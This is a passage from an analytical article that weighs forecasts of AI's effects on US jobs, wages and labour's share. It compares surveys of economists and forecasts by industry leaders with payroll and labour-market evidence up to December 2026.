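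The economists also expected ordinary families to get a small part of the gains. With rapid progress, the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than in their all-things-considered forecast, but median household income would be only 7% higher, at $100,000 instead of about $93,000. Labour's share of output would fall from 55.5% in 2025 to 45%. That would resemble Engels' pause, though they expected incomes to keep rising.

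Economists and the public disagreed much more about remedies. Among economists, 72% supported retraining for displaced workers and 14% supported a federal job guarantee, which 57% of the public favoured. Yet the economists forecast that, with rapid AI progress, the guarantee would raise labour force participation by two percentage points in 2030 and retraining would raise it by one. Their objections to the guarantee may therefore concern its cost or the quality of the jobs.

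### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the economy

Forecasts differed less between the groups than among the members of each group. The groups' median forecasts for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid AI progress range from 54.0% to 57.7%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the survey, gives a typical economist's 80% range as 45.5% to 61%. At 45.5%, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

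Disagreement about how the technology will develop explained almost none of the variation in the economists' forecasts of participation in 2050, though people often assume it is what divides optimists from pessimists. Karger and colleagues found that 57% of the variation came from individual economists being unsure what would happen in a given scenario, and another 40% came from economists disagreeing with one another about what would happen in that scenario. Disagreement about which scenario was likely accounted for only 0.2%.

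Two economists might both give rapid progress a 14% chance, while one expects displaced clerks to become care workers and the other expects them to retire early. McCulloch and Ricardo disagreed in much the same way, since both had the same machine in mind. The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this result. Each scenario combined office work with robotics, so two people who chose "rapid" may have imagined different machines, and some of their apparent disagreement about economics would then be about AI.

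A separate expert panel in February 2026 gives the result some support. It assigned the rapid scenario higher odds than this panel had, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed. By December 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, roughly the level the slow scenario set for the end of 2030, and AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Robots have further to go. If we drop the slow scenario and keep the economists' other odds in proportion, the chance of rapid progress rises from 14% to 23%, but their average forecast for participation in 2030 would fall by only about half a point. Faster progress would change these forecasts much only if it also persuaded economists that employers will adopt AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies.

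### What company leaders predicted

The best-known warnings have come from the people who sell AI. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. In June Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear while the world became much richer. Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, said that AI "will eliminate jobs".

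Only Amodei gave numbers and a deadline. His forecast is much gloomier than the median view of the AI specialists in the survey, about half of whom worked at AI companies. Even assuming rapid progress, they expected unemployment of 8% in 2050, below the bottom of the range he gave for 2030. Karger and colleagues caution that their sample may have missed the people in the industry who expect the fastest change.

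The low end of Amodei's range, 10% unemployment, would leave about as many adults out of work as the economists expected under rapid AI progress, a scenario they gave only a 14% chance. The two forecasts look further apart because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. With rapid progress, the economists expected 6% unemployment and 59.1% labor force participation in 2030, which would mean 55.6% of adults in work. If unemployment were 10% and participation matched the economists' ordinary forecast of 61%, 54.9% of adults would be working. At 20% unemployment, the high end of Amodei's range, the figure would be 48.8%, and none of the economists' median forecasts comes near that.

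He also said only "could" and gave no probability, so his warning won't be wrong if unemployment doesn't rise that far, and nobody can give it a Brier score. In November 2026 the unemployment rate was 4.0%, or 6.9 million people. For it to reach 10% by May 2030, about 10 million more people would have to lose their jobs, or fail to find a first one, and keep looking.

### Economists in the second half of 2026

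Newer surveys of economists ask about the next few months or years, so their answers will be easier to check. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search site, surveyed about 120 economists and labour market experts in July. Of those who gave a view, 52% expected AI to reduce US employment at least mildly over the following year, 35% expected a net gain and 13% expected no effect. Nearly all thought AI would raise productivity within three years, but only 4% expected the rise to be transformative.

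The panellists disagreed most sharply about programmers. When they named the occupations in which AI would destroy and create the most jobs, software development came near the top of both lists. Those who expected programming jobs to disappear tended to expect gains in neighbouring fields such as data analysis. Hobson's point of 1893 applies here, because nobody has yet measured how much more software customers will want if it becomes much cheaper to write.

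The panel was more worried about pay. About 57% expected AI to hold down the wages of college graduates over the next year, compared with 34% for workers without a degree. The Clark Center's economists were also more likely to take a position on earnings than on unemployment, about which most were unsure in May. More than half agreed that AI would reduce the earning potential of many high-skilled workers over ten years, and 13% disagreed, Chicago Booth Review reported. Daron Acemoglu, who was uncertain, saw little evidence outside coding and expected AI to displace customer service staff and other service workers instead.

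Most economists now worry about wages, while the public argument is mostly about lost jobs. The handloom weavers' experience suggests that this distinction is reasonable.

### What exposed workers have done and reported

Some workers have bargained over AI as the printers did over the Linotype. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract that followed, AI-written text can't reduce a writer's credit or pay, and studios can't require writers to use AI. Like the typographers' terms of the 1890s, these make sense only if the job lasts, so the writers seem to have feared low-paid rewriting work more than having no work.

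The closest thing so far to a count of jobs lost to AI is a survey of workers. In the summer of 2026, Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3% said yes and 95% said no. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. The results surprised Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist.

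Dixon's 3% is a small share but close to five million people, and it built up over about three and a half years. In an earlier survey, at the end of 2025, workers on average put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%. Losses would have to come about twelve times as fast to match that estimate. Workers usually overestimate the danger, but here the margin is much wider.

The 3% could be too high or too low. Workers don't always know why their employer dismissed them, and managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A survey of workers may also miss people who have given up looking for work. Most importantly, workers can't report losing jobs that employers never advertised, and the best evidence of harm from AI concerns hiring.

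### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, with people of the same age in less exposed ones. In the first version, from August 2025, employment in the exposed group had fallen by 13% relative to the other group. The estimate rose to 16% by November 2025 and to 19% in the August 2026 revision, which follows millions of workers to June 2026.

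This is a relative measure, so it does not show whether employment in the exposed group rose or fell. Suppose employment of young people started at 100 in both groups. If it had grown to 110 in the less exposed occupations, a gap of 19% would put the exposed group at 89. If it had grown to 125, the exposed group would be at 101, a slight increase.

The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many leave. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers. When telephone exchanges switched to dial service, by contrast, older operators suffered most, and girls who would have become operators found other work. The current pattern is closer to the effect of the typographers' rule that kept apprentices off the Linotype until 1903, although employers are now the ones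 limiting entry.

The three economists tested several other explanations. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they allow for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the gap also opened before generative AI. They call their findings early indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

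The trend also gives a rough check on Amodei's other prediction, about entry-level white-collar jobs. The gap has been growing by four to six percentage points a year, depending on which versions of the paper we compare. At that rate, it would reach between 35% and 43% by May 2030. That is surprisingly close to the half he predicted, but it applies to a narrower group, and a relative gap of that size does not mean that as many jobs have disappeared. The estimates are also not strictly comparable because the researchers expanded their data between versions.

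Young people who don't get an exposed job may find another one. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment in the government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, had said he was worried that unemployment among new graduates could be the highest in years. Their unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking made the rate nearly two points higher, but it still had not risen significantly.

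The survey finding does not contradict the payroll evidence. When cities switched to dial telephones, operators lost jobs, but young women's overall employment hardly changed. A national survey also includes fairly few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

The strongest reason to doubt that AI caused the fall in hiring comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, first published in 2025, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared changes in pay and hours between workers and workplaces that adopted AI chatbots and those that did not. According to a later summary of the paper, the estimates rule out effects of more than 2% on earnings or hours after two years, including in early-career jobs and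 among intensive users.

Karger and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard found a fall in early-career employment in Denmark similar to the American one, but the fall was not linked to whether firms had adopted AI. If AI were replacing junior staff, we would expect junior employment to fall most at the firms that used it.

Both results could be right. Suppose a law firm adopts a chatbot and its rival does not, but clients of both start drafting simple contracts themselves with AI. Both firms then need fewer trainees, and a comparison of the two finds no effect. The Danish method misses changes like this, which hit a whole occupation at once. The American method can pick them up, but can't easily separate the effect of AI from anything else that hits the same occupations. The American gap has widened steadily and is concentrated where AI replaces tasks, so AI is likely part of the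 cause, though how large a part is still unclear.

The Danish research also covers new tasks, which strongly influenced how earlier episodes ended. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that most employers in exposed occupations had begun using chatbots and that new AI-related tasks were widespread. A summary of the paper says these include tasks such as producing content, overseeing AI and fitting it into existing systems. The new tasks appeared within about three years, but so far they have not raised hours or pay.

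Martha Gimbel and three co-authors at the Budget Lab at Yale measured how fast the mix of occupations changed across the whole economy in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They wrote in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI had been automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk. They found broad stability. The mix was changing a little faster than in earlier periods, but the faster change had begun before AI spread, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025).

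The total can stay stable while a small group is harmed. If young people in exposed occupations held 2% of all jobs, a 19% gap among them would amount to about 0.4% of employment, which would be hard to notice in national data. The Yale figures also end in the summer of 2025, before much of the recent progress in AI.

### Payrolls, pay and labour's share

American employers had 6,000 fewer workers in November 2026 than in October, although economists had predicted a gain of about 90,000. The drop seemed to fit the pessimists' forecasts, but *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) notes that unemployment fell to 4.0%, from 4.5% a year earlier. If AI were destroying jobs faster than displaced workers could find new ones, unemployment should have risen unless those workers had stopped looking.

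Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, attributes most of the puzzle to the supply of workers. With little immigration and an ageing population, the country needs few new jobs each month to keep unemployment steady. He also warns against the widely repeated claim that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its population estimates every January without revising the earlier months. An experimental series that corrects for this shows the labour force growing by 337,000.

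The same problem affects any check on the participation forecasts. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) gives the rate as 61.8%. The rate was 62.6% in January 2025, so it has fallen faster than the economists' forecast of 61.0% for 2030 implies, but part of the fall may come from the adjustment. In February 2026, after the adjustment, the rate was 62.0%. It fell by 0.2 points over the next nine months, almost exactly the pace that would take it to 61.0% at the start of 2030. The rapid scenario would need a fall nearly three times as fast. Nine months of rounded figures are weak evidence, but so far they fit the economists' ordinary forecast better than the rapid scenario.

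Pay was the weakest part of the November report. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Rainey (2026) reports that hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so an hour's work bought slightly less than a year before. Rainey also credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs. This is a modern example of the oldest part of the compensation argument, that building the machines requires workers.

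It is much harder to show that AI is holding down pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), by Edlich and Slok of the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. In the most exposed occupations, real wage growth was 6.7% lower after 2023 and employment had not changed. This is hard to reconcile with the payroll evidence, in which employment changed and base pay did not. The effect on wages was by far the largest among service workers. Low-paid workers had won unusually large raises just after the pandemic, so their pay growth could have slowed even without AI.

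Productivity and the labour share matter most for an economy-wide forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The economists in Karger's survey had forecast productivity growth of 2.0% a year by 2030, or 3.2% with rapid progress, so this figure too is close to their ordinary forecast.

Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of national income in the third quarter of 2026. The International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. We can't compare this figure directly with the survey's forecast of 54.3% for 2030, because the survey used a different measure, which stood at 55.5% in 2025. But the economists did predict a fall. The task models would lead us to expect one from automation, though high profits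 for other reasons would also produce it.

### Which forecasts have results

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fink: graduates' unemployment could be the highest in years | Summer 2026 | No spike |
| Indeed's panel: unemployment of about 4.4% | End of 2026 | 4.0% in November, so probably too high |
| Indeed's panel: AI will reduce employment (52%) | July 2027 | Open, and hard to judge |
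| Workers: a 20% chance of losing their job to AI | End of 2027 | Open, but well above reported losses so far |
| Economists: participation of 61.0% | Start of 2030 | On course |
| Amodei: unemployment of 10–20% | May 2030 | 4.0%, open |
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | May 2030 | A 19% relative gap among young workers in exposed occupations |
| Clark Center's economists: lower earning potential for many skilled workers | 2036 | Open, with "many" undefined |
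| Altman: whole classes of jobs will disappear | No date | Can't be scored |

Only the first of these forecasts has clearly passed its date. Fink had said "could", so he was not strictly wrong, and neither will Amodei be if unemployment stays low. But graduates who took Fink's worry as a prediction for that summer were misled. Unemployment was 4.2% when Indeed's panel of economists answered, and assuming no change would have been closer to November's figure than the panel's forecast was. The most optimistic quarter of the panel did not expect unemployment to return to about 4% until the middle of 2027.

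The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the survey to find out which group forecasts best, but the results for 2030 may not show this clearly. The groups' forecasts range only from 2.4% to 2.5% for growth in the late 2020s and from 61.0% to 62.0% for participation, so a recession or another population adjustment could decide the ranking. Scoring individuals would be more informative, because their forecasts differ far more. The groups differ most in what they expect if progress is rapid, when AI specialists foresee growth of 5.3% a year by the late 2040s and economists 3.5%. Researchers can score those forecasts only if AI meets the description of rapid progress by the end of 2030, and even then they would have to wait nearly twenty years for the growth figures.
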